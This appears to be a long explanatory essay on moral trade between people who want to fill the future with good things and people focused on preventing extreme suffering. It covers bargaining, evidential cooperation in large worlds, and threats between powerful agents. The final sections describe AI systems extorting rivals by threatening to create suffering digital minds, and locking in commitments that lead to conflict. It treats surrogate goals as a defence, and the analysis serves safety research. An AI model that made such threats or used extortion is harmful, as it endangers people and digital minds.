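If fighting causes no losses, the upside-focused group gains 0.45 from the agreement and the downside-focused group gains 0.4. But campaigns use up money, and groups that race to build powerful AI may skip safety tests. If each side loses 0.1 by fighting, the gains rise to 0.55 and 0.5. The columns use separate scales, so these figures don't show which group gains more, but each group only has to compare the numbers in its own column.

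The groups could also avoid the losses from fighting by tossing a coin for control, which would be worth 0.5 to each, so a compromise has to be better than a lottery as well as a fight. A lottery that the upside-focused group wins with probability p is worth p to that group and 1 − p to the other. On a graph with the value to one group on each axis, every lottery therefore lies on the straight line between the two victories, (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the values add up to 1. Both groups can gain more than they would from a lottery only if some joint outcome lies above this line. The agreement in the table is well above it, since 0.95 + 0.9 = 1.85.

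An outcome above the line may still need adjusting before both sides accept it. Suppose the only joint plan has weak safeguards and is worth 0.95 to the upside-focused group but 0.2 to the downside-focused group. The total is 1.15, but the downside-focused group would rather take its even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. The groups could hold a lottery with a 60% chance of the joint plan and a 40% chance that the downside-focused group gets its way. The lottery is worth 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 to the upside-focused group and 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.52 to the downside-focused group, so both do better than 0.5. Ord suggests lotteries for cases like this, or side payments, such as moving some donations to a charity the other party prefers.

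In some conflicts, no compromise is better for both sides than a gamble on who gets everything. Tomasik imagines one faction that wants to maximize paperclips and another that wants to maximize staples. If nothing can be both and each faction values its product strictly in proportion to the amount, an equal split gives each half the value of getting everything, which is also what each would expect from a coin toss. The only gain from splitting would be avoiding the losses from a fight.

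Some agents would do better to gamble on getting everything than to split the resources. Suppose an agent wants to turn all available matter into one enormous happy brain, and thinks the brain's value grows with the square of its size. Half the matter would give it a quarter of the maximum value, while a 50% chance of getting all the matter has an expected value of half the maximum. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

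### How well the two camps fit together

Upside-focused groups mainly want to fill space with good things, while downside-focused groups mainly want to keep certain things out of it, so they have better prospects for compromise than the paperclip and staple makers. Tomasik notes that people who care only about suffering might want some computing power to work out how to reduce it, but have no wish to fill the cosmos with anything. They could give up the stars and planets they might otherwise have won if the others agreed to avoid computing methods that cause suffering, even when the alternatives need slightly more resources. Tomasik compares the suffering to pollution, which a factory's neighbors might pay the factory to reduce.

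How well a compromise suits both groups depends on how reliable the safeguards are. If they failed for only one being in ten billion, as in Althaus and Gloor's example, an upside-focused group might consider them almost perfect, while a downside-focused group might still prefer a far smaller civilization with fewer victims. At a constant failure rate, doubling the size of the civilization doubles the number of victims, so growth that advances the upside-focused group's goals conflicts with the other group's.

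The two groups may also want incompatible things. Some people value wild nature with real predators. Tomasik cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who said he would be less satisfied if robots replaced the predators in his woods. Others want settlers on distant planets to live without supervision, but strict safeguards might require inspecting every computer capable of running a mind. People who fear oppression could see that much surveillance as a step towards a different dystopia. A person who thinks happiness can't make up for even mild suffering would probably reject any large civilization, however well protected.

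### Why such deals are hard to make

Moral trade is rare in practice. Ord describes websites that let American voters swap votes in the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections. For example, a Ralph Nader supporter in a closely contested state could vote for Al Gore, while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. Several sites closed because their owners feared prosecution, although a federal appeals court later ruled that the swaps were legal. In 2012 another site, Repledge, planned to match donations intended for the two main parties and send the money to charity instead. The Federal Election Commission split 3–3 over a request for advice, and Repledge closed before making any trades, presumably because the legal questions were unresolved.

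Pelc argues in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (2025) that even pro-life and pro-choice advocates could gain from well-designed exchanges. Tomasik suggests several reasons why they don't make such exchanges. Each side may overrate its own campaigners, and donors may give to show loyalty more than to change policy. People also hold some values sacred, and offering them money to give way on these can make them less willing to compromise. They may still accept a deal in which the other side concedes something it holds sacred.

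A deal is only worth making if the other party would have acted differently without it. Ord calls confidence about this "counterfactual trust". Victoria has to believe that Paul wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, and Paul may not know whether he would have. Shoppers rarely have this problem, since a greengrocer wouldn't have given them the vegetables for free. Contracts don't solve this problem, and the longer a deal lasts, the harder it is to guess what people would have done without it.

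Jeff Kaufman adds in *Counterfactual Trust* that a gift to a compromise charity may free other donors to spend their money on things the giver opposes. A similar problem could arise with AI if a company promised safeguards for digital minds in exchange for political support when it had already planned those safeguards. Ord thinks short agreements between people who know each other's character are the least vulnerable to such problems.

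**Enforcing the agreement.** Ord suggests that the parties check receipts, end the deal if someone cheats, or deposit money with a third party and forfeit it if they break the deal. But these methods work only while each side can punish the other. Whoever wins a race to build AGI may have nothing to fear from the losers, and so could break a promise to share power afterwards. The parties would have to build the compromise into the AI system or keep joint control of it throughout.

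Compromise is also harder for people who judge actions only by their consequences. Most versions of their theory imply that they should keep the benefits and break the deal if the other side has already done its part and nobody can punish a breach. Ord notes that someone with a firm rule against breaking promises may therefore be a more attractive partner.

Distance would make enforcement harder in a civilization that had spread through space. Tomasik considers a congress at the center of the Virgo Supercluster, which is 110 million light-years across. Representatives from the edge would need 55 million years to arrive, and the congress's decisions would take as long to travel back. A distant galaxy could also destroy any inspectors that other galaxies sent. He suggests that factions divide up space before anyone leaves, or send the same agreed mixture of projects everywhere. Both plans assume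 that digital agents can keep their goals for billions of years, which he thinks would be very hard.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They suggest that superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable and let negotiations take very little time and effort, but nobody has shown how an unbreakable contract would work.

**Bargaining with someone much stronger.** In the table, both groups had even odds. If the upside-focused group instead has a 97% chance of winning, a fight is worth 0.97 to it, so it will refuse an agreement worth 0.95. Ignoring losses from fighting, it will accept these safeguards only if the downside-focused group has more than a 5% chance of winning. The few people who now work on s-risks surely have much less power than that. They could ask for less demanding safeguards, perhaps ones that the stronger group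 rates at 0.99 and they rate at 0.5. A group with a 3% chance of winning would still gain enormously from such an agreement.

Tomasik works through a less extreme case, in which the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%. He uses the mathematician John Nash's method, which chooses the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. With Tomasik's assumed curve of possible compromises, the ecologists get about 88 and the welfarists about 34, compared with the 80 and 20 they could expect without a deal. Both sides get more than their share of power. *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, also presents this as the main attraction of compromise.

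However, the terms of a compromise depend much more on power than on fairness. Tomasik accepts that in these bargains "might makes right". He advises small movements that expect to grow not to settle early for too little, though waiting is also risky. In 2010 Groupon turned down a $5.75 billion offer from Google, and two years later it was worth less than that.

**Exaggerating one's demands.** Ord worries that someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might start eating it in the hope that vegetarians will pay them to stop. Negotiators could also misstate their values. The downside-focused group in the table might claim the agreement is worth only 0.4 to it and demand a much smaller civilization. If the other group exaggerates too, they may conclude no deal is possible and fight, even though both would have gained from the original proposal. Ord replies that people would stop making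 offers if they saw that the offers made matters worse, but this limits the damage only if they notice in time.

A deal can satisfy everyone who negotiates it while harming someone who can't take part. Ord thinks such harms are unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all moral views take part in trades, but animals and digital minds can't. Tomasik imagines a robotics company whose highly effective training method makes its robots suffer. After a long fight over a ban, the company and its critics agree that it may use the method only if it convinces an ethics committee that the need is clear. This would greatly reduce suffering, but the robots still trained this way would have had no say in the agreement.

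MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that much past moral progress came from mistreated people who protested, went on strike and organized. Chickens can't do any of this, and humans kill about 200 million of them a day. Designers could even create digital minds that never complain about their treatment. The interests of such beings would count in a bargain only if someone with power chose to use some of that power on their behalf. But if treating digital minds well turns out to take few resources, even a small minority who cared could persuade an indifferent majority to do it.

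### Whether trade could lead to a near-best future

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether moral trade could go beyond preventing the worst futures and bring about one close to the best achievable, even if, as they argue in *No Easy Eutopia*, such futures are a narrow target. They don't expect most people to agree on the right values. Today's agreement about health and wealth is weak evidence that people will, since both are useful for almost any purpose. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their differences could grow as they do more, just as two walkers who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions get farther apart as they go.

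MacAskill and Moorhouse place more hope in partial agreement combined with trade, which they consider the most likely way to reach an excellent future. Suppose a minority reaches the correct moral view and wants to devote most of its resources to acting on it. If power is evenly spread, this minority could be as small as one in a million people. The majority might be content with a pleasant civilization in the Milky Way and let the minority have the other galaxies, which would give both groups almost everything they wanted.

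The plan works because the majority's wishes are easy to satisfy. Deals are much harder to strike between groups with linear values, for whom twice the resources are worth twice as much. People who become millions of times richer may soon have all the comforts they want, and their remaining wishes may be linear, such as a wish to own ever more galaxies. Having similar values doesn't necessarily help. Two groups that want to devote space to worshipping different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if one person in 1,000 is altruistic, about one in 100 people with roughly linear preferences of any kind will be altruists.

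A follow-up, Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), estimates that two parties with linear values can at most about double what each would get alone. Even a perfect compromise could only use their combined resources almost as well, by each party's standards, as that party would have used its own share.

The gains can be far larger if many people share a goal that each cares about only a little. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each values simulations of themselves 1,000 times as much as happy civilizations, and doesn't care about simulations of anyone else. Acting alone, they all simulate themselves. If they all create happy civilizations instead, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much to them, which makes everyone 1,000 times better off by their own standards.

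However, each person would do even better if everyone else switched and they didn't. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs fails if one person refuses, and one that needs only 90% to sign tempts people to let others do it. Some might change their values so that nobody would ask them to pay. *Moral public goods are a big deal* therefore favors spreading power widely under governments that can collect taxes. Preventing extreme suffering could be one of the goals they fund, since so many moral views support it. But people might also agree to pay for something terrible, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

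Trade could also fail for political reasons. If only a few people hold power, the best values may not be represented among them. A majority might ban things that matter little to it but a lot to a minority. MacAskill, in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, compares this to laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist could see as a ban on some of the best experiences money can buy. The timing of a bargain matters too, because people who would settle for a comfortable life today might demand galaxies once they were rich. And groups could use threats to extract concessions, which might destroy most of the value that trade creates.

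MacAskill's best guess is that the future, if humanity survives, will on average be worth 5–10% of what it could be. He raised this estimate from below 1% partly because of the possibility of partial agreement and trade. But the estimate leaves out s-risks, an omission he calls "a big caveat", so we can't use it to judge how far compromise would reduce the chance of a dystopian future.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one commenter questions whether people should aim at a target as narrow as the best future, because on MacAskill and Moorhouse's own account humanity will probably miss it, even with trade. The commenter would rather improve institutions so that society keeps moving towards better conditions, wherever that leads. People who want to prevent dystopias could readily agree, since they can try to avoid terrible futures without knowing what the best one looks like.

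LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) also starts from institutions rather than ideal outcomes. It argues that liberal institutions succeed by continually discovering better futures, and that they have brought humanity through changes as large as industrialization and the atomic age. This record is more encouraging for people who can vote and organize than for animals, since factory farming developed under many of the same institutions.

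In the same thread, Moorhouse explained that he and MacAskill had left out very bad futures to keep their argument focused, not because they thought such futures were negligible. He also described a more modest position that he considers coherent, in which someone would be satisfied if their own part of the universe went well and everyone else, perhaps because of a trade, avoided what that person finds morally repugnant. Many downside-focused people want something close to this, but would insist on the second condition far more than the first.

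## Reasons to cooperate when no deal can be struck

Most people whose values differ from those of s-risk researchers will never negotiate with them. Many have never heard of s-risks, and many who will shape the future have not been born. Some of these researchers still recommend helping people with other values when doing so requires little sacrifice. A few of their reasons are familiar from everyday life, while others depend on disputed ideas about rational choice.

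### Reputation, repeated dealings and humility

Tomasik's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014) proposes, as a rule of thumb, that people should help those with other values when they can do a lot for them while sacrificing little of their own aims. They should also give up small gains that would seriously harm those people, but stop being generous if the other side proves uncooperative.

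In his example, fans of two text editors, Emacs and Vi, run rival clubs with booths at a university fair. If a club helps organize the fair, each club gets 10 signups. If it works on its own booth instead, it gets 15 and its rival gets none. Each club thinks the other editor is harmful, so it counts a signup for its rival as −0.5. Helping to organize is therefore worth 10 − 5 = 5 to a club, and working on its booth is worth 15. Each entry in the table gives the total value to the Emacs club first and the Vi club second.

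| | Vi club helps to organize | Vi club works on its booth |
|---|---|---|
| Emacs club helps to organize | 10, 10 | −2.5, 20 |
| Emacs club works on its booth | 20, −2.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

Each club gains 10 by working on its own booth, whatever its rival does. But if both do this, each ends up with 7.5 instead of 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, but both do worse if both refuse than if both cooperate.

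The best choice may change if the fair takes place every year. A club that exploits a helpful rival gains 10 this year. If the rival then never helps again, the club loses 2.5 in each later year, so four later years cancel the gain. Research generally finds that repeated games encourage cooperation, especially when nobody knows which round will be the last.

Tomasik adds that people tend to feel grateful to those who help them, even when they have nothing further to gain, and that a group's reputation spreads to people it has never dealt with. Each act of cooperation also slightly strengthens a broader norm of cooperation. In the 1980s and 1990s, for example, many formerly reluctant states joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly because joining had come to be seen as part of being a good international citizen.

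Some of the benefits of cooperation matter especially to people who want to prevent s-risks. *Why altruists should be cooperative* (Vinding, 2020) points out that almost everyone would like to avoid the worst s-risks, and that most people would support preventing intense suffering if they had to give up almost nothing. Altruists who shame or insult these people could lose that support. Vinding also thinks that the most worrying s-risks may come from conflict, with polarization, hatred and revenge among the main risk factors. If so, an aggressive campaign against suffering could make these s-risks more likely, and could even give an enemy a reason to attack what altruists care about.

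Tomasik suspects that people cooperate too little because they want to prove their loyalty to a cause, and berating outsiders is an easy way to do it. He also warns that fear of confrontation can make people too accommodating. His example of misplaced generosity is Barack Obama, who in his view repeatedly made concessions to Republicans and got nothing in return.

It is hard to say how much a group should help others. If others always returned favors in full, it should help whenever they would gain more than it gave up, because they could make up its loss and both sides could share the rest. In practice, many favors go unnoticed or unreturned. If a group expects to get back only a fifth of the benefit it provides, it should help only when that benefit is more than five times what it gives up.

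Tomasik calls his arguments individually weak, and most of them share a limitation. Reputation and reciprocity give people a reason to help those who can notice and respond, especially the powerful, but almost no reason to help animals or digital minds. They also seem to permit secret betrayal, though Tomasik advises against it because people often get caught and because he thinks really wanting to help works better.

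Humility about their own values gives people a reason to cooperate even when no one else can see whether they do. They would have different values if they had different genes and a different upbringing, and new arguments or experiences may yet change the values they have. Tomasik therefore treats other people's moral beliefs as some evidence of what he would believe if he were better informed. This argument will not persuade someone who thinks well-informed people would still disagree, but Tomasik considers the other arguments for cooperation sufficient.

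These reasons support Tomasik's advice to compromise with people who want to settle space. He also asks those people to concentrate on making settlement more humane and better governed, and less on making it more likely.

### A shared rule of valuing reflection

Under Tomasik's rule, people still pursue their own values, with some allowance for other people's. Gloor suggested going further in his 2018 essay on priorities. He thinks people who study population ethics may settle on one of a few positions and then rarely change their minds. They could all agree to value whatever people would believe after long and careful moral reflection. They would then choose projects by how well these serve each of the common positions, weighted by the probability that people would adopt it after reflecting.

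This resembles methods for acting under moral uncertainty, but people who feel certain could adopt it too. They would act as if they were unsure, because everyone may do better if they all do. Suppose reflection would lead half of people to an upside-focused view and half to a downside-focused one. An upside-focused group and a downside-focused group can each carry out one project, with these invented values.

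| Project | Upside-focused value | Downside-focused value | Value under the shared rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan upside project | 10 | −8 | 1 |
| Partisan downside project | −8 | 10 | 1 |
| Joint project | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If each group picks its own favorite project, the total is worth 10 − 8 = 2 to each group, compared with 12 if both follow the rule and choose joint projects. For someone focused on suffering, following the rule would mean dropping work that badly damages other people's hopes for the future and doing more work that both groups want.

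The rule is less attractive to a small minority. If reflection would lead 95% of people to the upside-focused view, the partisan upside project scores 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 8 = 9.1, which beats the joint project's 6. Both groups would then carry out the partisan upside project, leaving the downside-focused group worse off by a total of 16. That group would do better to ignore the rule.

Nobody knows the real percentages, partly because "careful reflection" could mean many things. Gloor imagines copies of a person's mind living in different virtual worlds, talking to the best philosophers and trying out other moral intuitions. The copies might still disagree, so the person would need a way to combine their answers. A process that could change anything might also discard convictions the person is sure they want to keep. Gloor says the rule would work only if people had a fairly accurate idea of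 where reflection leads and what each position implies in practice.

Nothing stops a group from praising the rule while also pursuing its own partisan project. Gloor thinks that even small steps towards taking other views into account would create a lot of value, so people needn't adopt the rule completely. But a group that is certain of its values still needs a reason to take those steps when nobody would notice if it didn't.

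### Cooperating with strangers beyond reach

One possible reason is that a group's choice may be evidence of what similar groups are choosing. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, applies this idea to beings too far away to ever exchange signals with us. Researchers now call this application evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

He begins with a game adapted from one by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each receive a letter and must answer "C" or "D" without talking to one another. Someone who answers C gives each of the other 19 players $2, while someone who answers D gets $5. Each player therefore gets $38 if everyone answers C, but only $5 if everyone answers D. The letter says the organizer chose these players because they think alike about strange problems like this one.

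According to causal decision theory, people should choose the act with the best expected effects. One player's answer has no effect on the other 19, so she should answer D and take the $5.

According to evidential decision theory, people should choose the act that would be the best news about the world, including news about things the act doesn't cause. So a player should answer C if her doing so is strong enough evidence that the other players are answering C too.

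"Strong enough" here means that answering C raises the probability that each other player answers C by more than 5 ÷ 38, or about 13 percentage points. Above that threshold, she expects to earn more by answering C, because the others can give her up to 19 × $2 = $38. With exact copies of herself, the increase would be close to 100 points.

This reasoning rarely applies to people on Earth, because they usually have better evidence about one another. In one of Oesterheld's variations, a postal worker who predicts the answers almost perfectly tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will choose D. The player's choice then adds hardly any information about the others' choices. We have no such information about distant civilizations. If the universe is large enough, some of them probably contain beings who reason about these problems as we do but want different things.

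Suppose a woman who cares only about suffering lives in a world that has almost none left. She could remove a little more, which is worth 1 to her, or help create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to people elsewhere with other values. Far away, another woman, who cares mainly about art, lives in a fascinating world full of misery that she could relieve with little effort. If the two think alike, then the first woman choosing to help is evidence that the second will help too.

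### When cooperation would pay

Let N be the number of similar reasoners with other values, and b the benefit to the woman's values if one of them cooperates. Let c be the loss to her values if she cooperates, and d how much her cooperating raises the probability that each of them cooperates.

If she refuses, each of the others cooperates with some probability p, so she can expect N × p of them to do so. If she cooperates, she can expect N × (p + d). The difference is N × d additional cooperators, each worth b to her. She should therefore cooperate if

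N × b × d > c.

The probability p has dropped out, so the number of distant reasoners who would cooperate anyway makes no difference to her decision. If N is 1,000,000, b is 0.001, d is 0.01 and c is 1, the left side is 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10, so cooperating gains ten times what she gives up. She breaks even when d is 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. If d is only one in ten million, the left side falls to 0.0001 and she should refuse.

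The people the woman helps don't have to be the ones who help her. Suppose A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A. If the three reason alike, A's choice to help B is evidence that C will help A. So she doesn't need to identify the people who help her or check what they did. Oesterheld adds that the woman gains nothing in this way from helping beings who don't reason like this at all.

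In his idealized case, the reasoners are perfectly correlated, face the same choice, and each help one randomly chosen cooperator. Each should help whenever the recipient gains more than the helper gives up, with no preference for their own values. This goes much further than Tomasik's rule, which covers only favors that require little of the helper.

Real situations are less symmetrical. Oesterheld imagines three players with different amounts of strawberry and vanilla cake and different tastes. Many ways of sharing the cake would make all three happier, but they cannot talk, so they may not pick the same one. He proposes that all cooperators maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's values, but people who can't communicate may choose different weights. Bargaining theory offers methods for picking a fair compromise even when people are unsure of each other's preferences, but distant strangers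 would also have to settle on the same method.

### Whether the reasoning holds

Someone who accepts causal decision theory will reject ECL, because nothing she does affects the distant reasoners. In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% endorsed the causal option in Newcomb's problem, the standard test case, and 20% endorsed the other option. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to endorse the causal option.

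A common objection to evidential decision theory involves an imaginary gene that makes people both chew gum and develop deadly throat abscesses. Chewing gum helps people whether or not they have the gene. Among those who have it, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Yet someone who treats her choice as evidence might avoid gum because chewing suggests she has the gene. Oesterheld replies that a gene influencing behavior is different from two minds working through the same problem. He adds that someone who decides after reading the medical study learns little about her genes from her choice, because the study already explains why she made it.

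Defenders of ECL also point to cases where causal decision theory seems to give bad advice, such as not to cooperate with an exact copy of oneself. Someone unsure which decision theory is right might give ECL some weight because so much would be at stake if it were correct. But Gloor's objection to letting the theory with the highest stakes dominate would apply here too.

**Weak correlation.** Oesterheld accepts that most distant beings won't reason as we do. Even if 99.99% of them are irrelevant, the rest could number a billion. If one person's cooperation raises the probability that each of these cooperates by one percentage point, she can expect 10 million additional cooperators. He denies that this is a gamble on a tiny probability. If a box holds a million balls, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. However,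 the comparison fails if the same uncertainty applies to all the beings at once, for example if there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that any of them reason like us.

A more damaging possibility is that her choice is better evidence about people who share her values. If she stops working on suffering to help others, distant people who also care about suffering may do the same, and she loses their work as well. Let M be the number of these allies, and e the amount by which her cooperating raises the probability that each of them cooperates. If each ally who cooperates also gives up c, the condition becomes

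N × b × d > c × (1 + M × e).

With the earlier numbers, the left side is still 10. If she has 10,000 allies and e is 0.002, the right side is 1 × (1 + 20) = 21, so cooperating is no longer worthwhile. If e is 0.0005, the right side is 6 and it is still worthwhile. A larger universe doesn't by itself determine which side is greater, because it may contain proportionally more allies as well as more strangers.

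DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, models decision-making in a way that plausibly makes agents much more correlated with those who share their values. He doubts that ECL should guide humans or early AI systems, and thinks it probably shouldn't guide advanced superintelligences either. Oesterheld's main reply to this kind of worry is that a method of reasoning is compatible with almost any values. For example, a paperclip maker and a philanthropist could both use evidential decision theory. That makes some correlation across values credible, but it doesn't show that d is large enough compared with e.

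Buhler (2023), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, argues that a shared decision theory isn't enough to correlate two people's decisions. They must also have seen similar evidence and process it in similar ways. He suspects that even the same woman on two different days might fail this test if her mood was different or someone else explained the problem to her. This test may be too strict, since Buhler treats correlation as all or nothing, while Oesterheld's argument needs only a small change in probability. Buhler says that he asserted his views more strongly than he held them, and that they may since have changed.

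**Ignorance of distant values.** We can't cooperate with distant beings without some idea of what they want. Oesterheld thinks biological and cultural evolution provide weak evidence about this. He also considers only beings who care about what happens far away, since we can't benefit the others. Buhler replies that the few whose decisions correlate with a particular person's may not be typical even of this group. That person could then make sacrifices for values that none of them hold and get nothing back. Buhler quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who strongly suspects that any such efforts at our present level of understanding will look very misguided in hindsight, even if the decision theory behind them is right.

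ECL also requires a universe with enough similar reasoners. Cosmologists take seriously the idea that the universe extends far beyond what we can observe, and some interpretations of quantum physics imply many parallel worlds, but nobody knows how common intelligent life is. If there were only a 50% chance of a large enough universe, the expected gain in the first example would fall from 10 to 5, which is still more than the cost. An infinite universe causes a different problem. If infinitely many beings each gain $1, ordinary arithmetic gives the same total as if each had gained $2, so we can no longer use N × b × d to decide which act is better. Many other theories that add up value have the same problem.

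The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of work on ECL states that the subject is "not currently one of our research priorities". Some of the early research took place there, so not everyone who knows the idea well thinks it deserves more of their time.

For someone focused on suffering, accepting ECL might change less than its scale suggests. Oesterheld recommends promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, which she already has everyday reasons to support. ECL would change what she does if she could do much more for other values than for her own, perhaps by helping to build a flourishing society after the easiest ways of reducing suffering were used up. Buhler would tell her to keep working on s-risks. Oesterheld's other main recommendation is to make sure that our smarter descendants, including future AI systems, reason well about this kind of cooperation. She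 could then leave the guesses about alien values to them.

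## Threats between powerful agents, and how to make them harmless

Knowing what someone values makes it possible to offer them a good deal, but also to threaten them effectively. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If he refuses, the animals may suffer. If he gives in, she spends the resources on things he considers worthless. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

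Powerful AI systems could make such threats on a much larger scale. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann considers an AI that controls valuable resources and has learned what humans want. A rival AI could try to extort the resources by threatening to do what humans least want, such as killing people. If digital minds can suffer, it could also threaten to create vast numbers of miserable ones. The rival needn't be spiteful, because it would use suffering only as a means of getting the resources. Such threats could make an AI that cares about suffering a more tempting target than an indifferent one.

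This route to an s-risk is speculative. It requires at least two parties powerful enough to do enormous harm, and nobody able to stop them.

### What executed threats could cost

Threats that are carried out could undo much of what MacAskill and Moorhouse hope to gain from moral trade. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a civilization spends 98% of its resources on good things and 2% on carrying out threats. If a unit of resources does 100 times as much harm in a threat as it does good elsewhere, the total value is 98 − 2 × 100 = −102. The factor of 100 could come from a moral view that gives suffering extra weight, or from misery taking fewer resources to produce than happiness.

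The result can be just as bad on the views discussed earlier in which goods and bads level off separately, so that even rare bads approach their limit. If that limit is at least as large as the limit on goods, the total value would be zero at best. A small share of executed threats does little damage if goods and bads are added together before the total levels off, and bads don't weigh much more than goods. But most of the views MacAskill and Moorhouse consider are sensitive to threats, so they conclude that people should try hard to prevent threats, even if this requires considerable sacrifice.

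Extortion could also do harm even if no one carries out a threat. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to those who are more willing. A legal system might prevent this, but MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that all groups would agree to one or that it would last. They say they haven't studied threats in depth and that there is little public writing on the subject, partly because people who know it well are cautious about publishing.

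### Why rational agents still fight

Intelligent agents sometimes fail to reach a settlement, which is puzzling because carrying out a threat usually harms the threatener too, as war harms both armies. The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard explanation in 1995. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, both want a resource worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning a war over it, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting itself. War is therefore worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B, so any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both.

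Private information is one reason they might fight anyway. If each has a secret weapon and believes it has a 75% chance of winning, each expects 65 from war, and no division of 100 gives both 65. Sharing what they know would help, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and a secret weapon may stop working once the enemy knows about it.

Commitment problems can also cause war. Suppose A is growing stronger and would have a 90% chance of winning a war next year. That war would be worth 80 to A, so B can expect at most 20 from a settlement then. Attacking now has an expected value of 30 for B, so B does better by attacking unless A can bind itself not to use its future strength. AI capabilities can grow quickly and are hard to measure, which could make both problems worse. Fearon also considered prizes that can't be divided, but thought they mattered less because the parties can usually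 add side payments.

Advanced AI systems might solve these problems better than governments do, by inspecting each other's code or building successors that have to keep a promise. But A and B could still disagree about what is fair. A might think it deserves at least 65 because it did most of the work, while B thinks A deserves at most 55. If each has bound itself to refuse any offer it considers unfair, they will fight, even though both know that giving A 60 would be better than war.

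The ability to make binding commitments can cause conflict. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before noticing that the demands are incompatible. Each could instead promise to back down in a clash, but an AI known to back down gives others a reason to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* similarly argues that transparency could make aggressive commitments more credible as well as cooperative ones.

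*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) calls a conflict costly if all the agents involved would have preferred some other available outcome. The introduction to the same Center on Long-Term Risk series, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, uses this definition to identify two ways that AIs could end up in a destructive conflict. There may be no outcome that all of them prefer to fighting, for instance because one of them is spiteful. Or they may be capable enough to fight a costly war but not capable enough to avoid it. Greater intelligence might remove the second cause but not the first.

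### Giving threats a harmless target

An agent could try to protect itself by committing never to give in to threats. If everyone believed this, nobody would gain by threatening it. But a threatener may have made its own commitment first, or may doubt that the agent will hold firm, and then the threat goes ahead. Surrogate goals are meant for such cases. Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann published and named the idea a year later, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

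In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can demand money by threatening to kill her. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob now threatens to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, because she dreads the sphere. But if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he only makes a metal sphere, and she stays alive.

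Suppose an agent gives in to a threat half the time, losing 8 each time it does. When it refuses, the threatener carries out the threat a fifth of the time, causing a loss of 100. The chance of an executed threat is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, with an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10. Concessions add 0.5 × 8 = 4, for a total of 14. If the same threat is aimed at a surrogate goal and everyone behaves as before, the threat is still carried out 10% of the time, but this causes no loss by the agent's original values, so the total expected loss falls to the 4 from concessions.

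The condition that everyone behaves as before is hard to meet. The threatener has to believe in the surrogate goal. If Bob thinks Alice is bluffing about the sphere, he will threaten her life instead, though this leaves her no worse off than without the surrogate goal. Alice also has a reason to hide the goal once she has it, because nobody can exploit a fear they don't know about. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it. An AI might meet the condition more easily, since others could inspect or simulate it, and its developers could include the surrogate goal from the start.

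The threatener must also have no reason to prefer the original target. If Alice gives in less often to threats about spheres, Bob will go back to threatening her life. DiGiovanni suggests the agent should be just as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to a real threat that would be very slightly worse for the threatener to carry out. Bob then has a small reason to switch to the surrogate threat. If he isn't fully convinced that Alice has changed, she may need to offer him a larger advantage.

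But the surrogate goal shouldn't make threats more attractive overall. Death threats are illegal, for example, but threats to manufacture a sphere may not be, so threateners might make more of them. If the agent with the expected loss of 14 received four times as many threats after adopting the surrogate goal, it would lose 4 × 4 = 16 through concessions and would have been better off without the goal. Making threats less attractive is also risky, because threateners might punish agents for adopting such a goal by harming what those agents really value.

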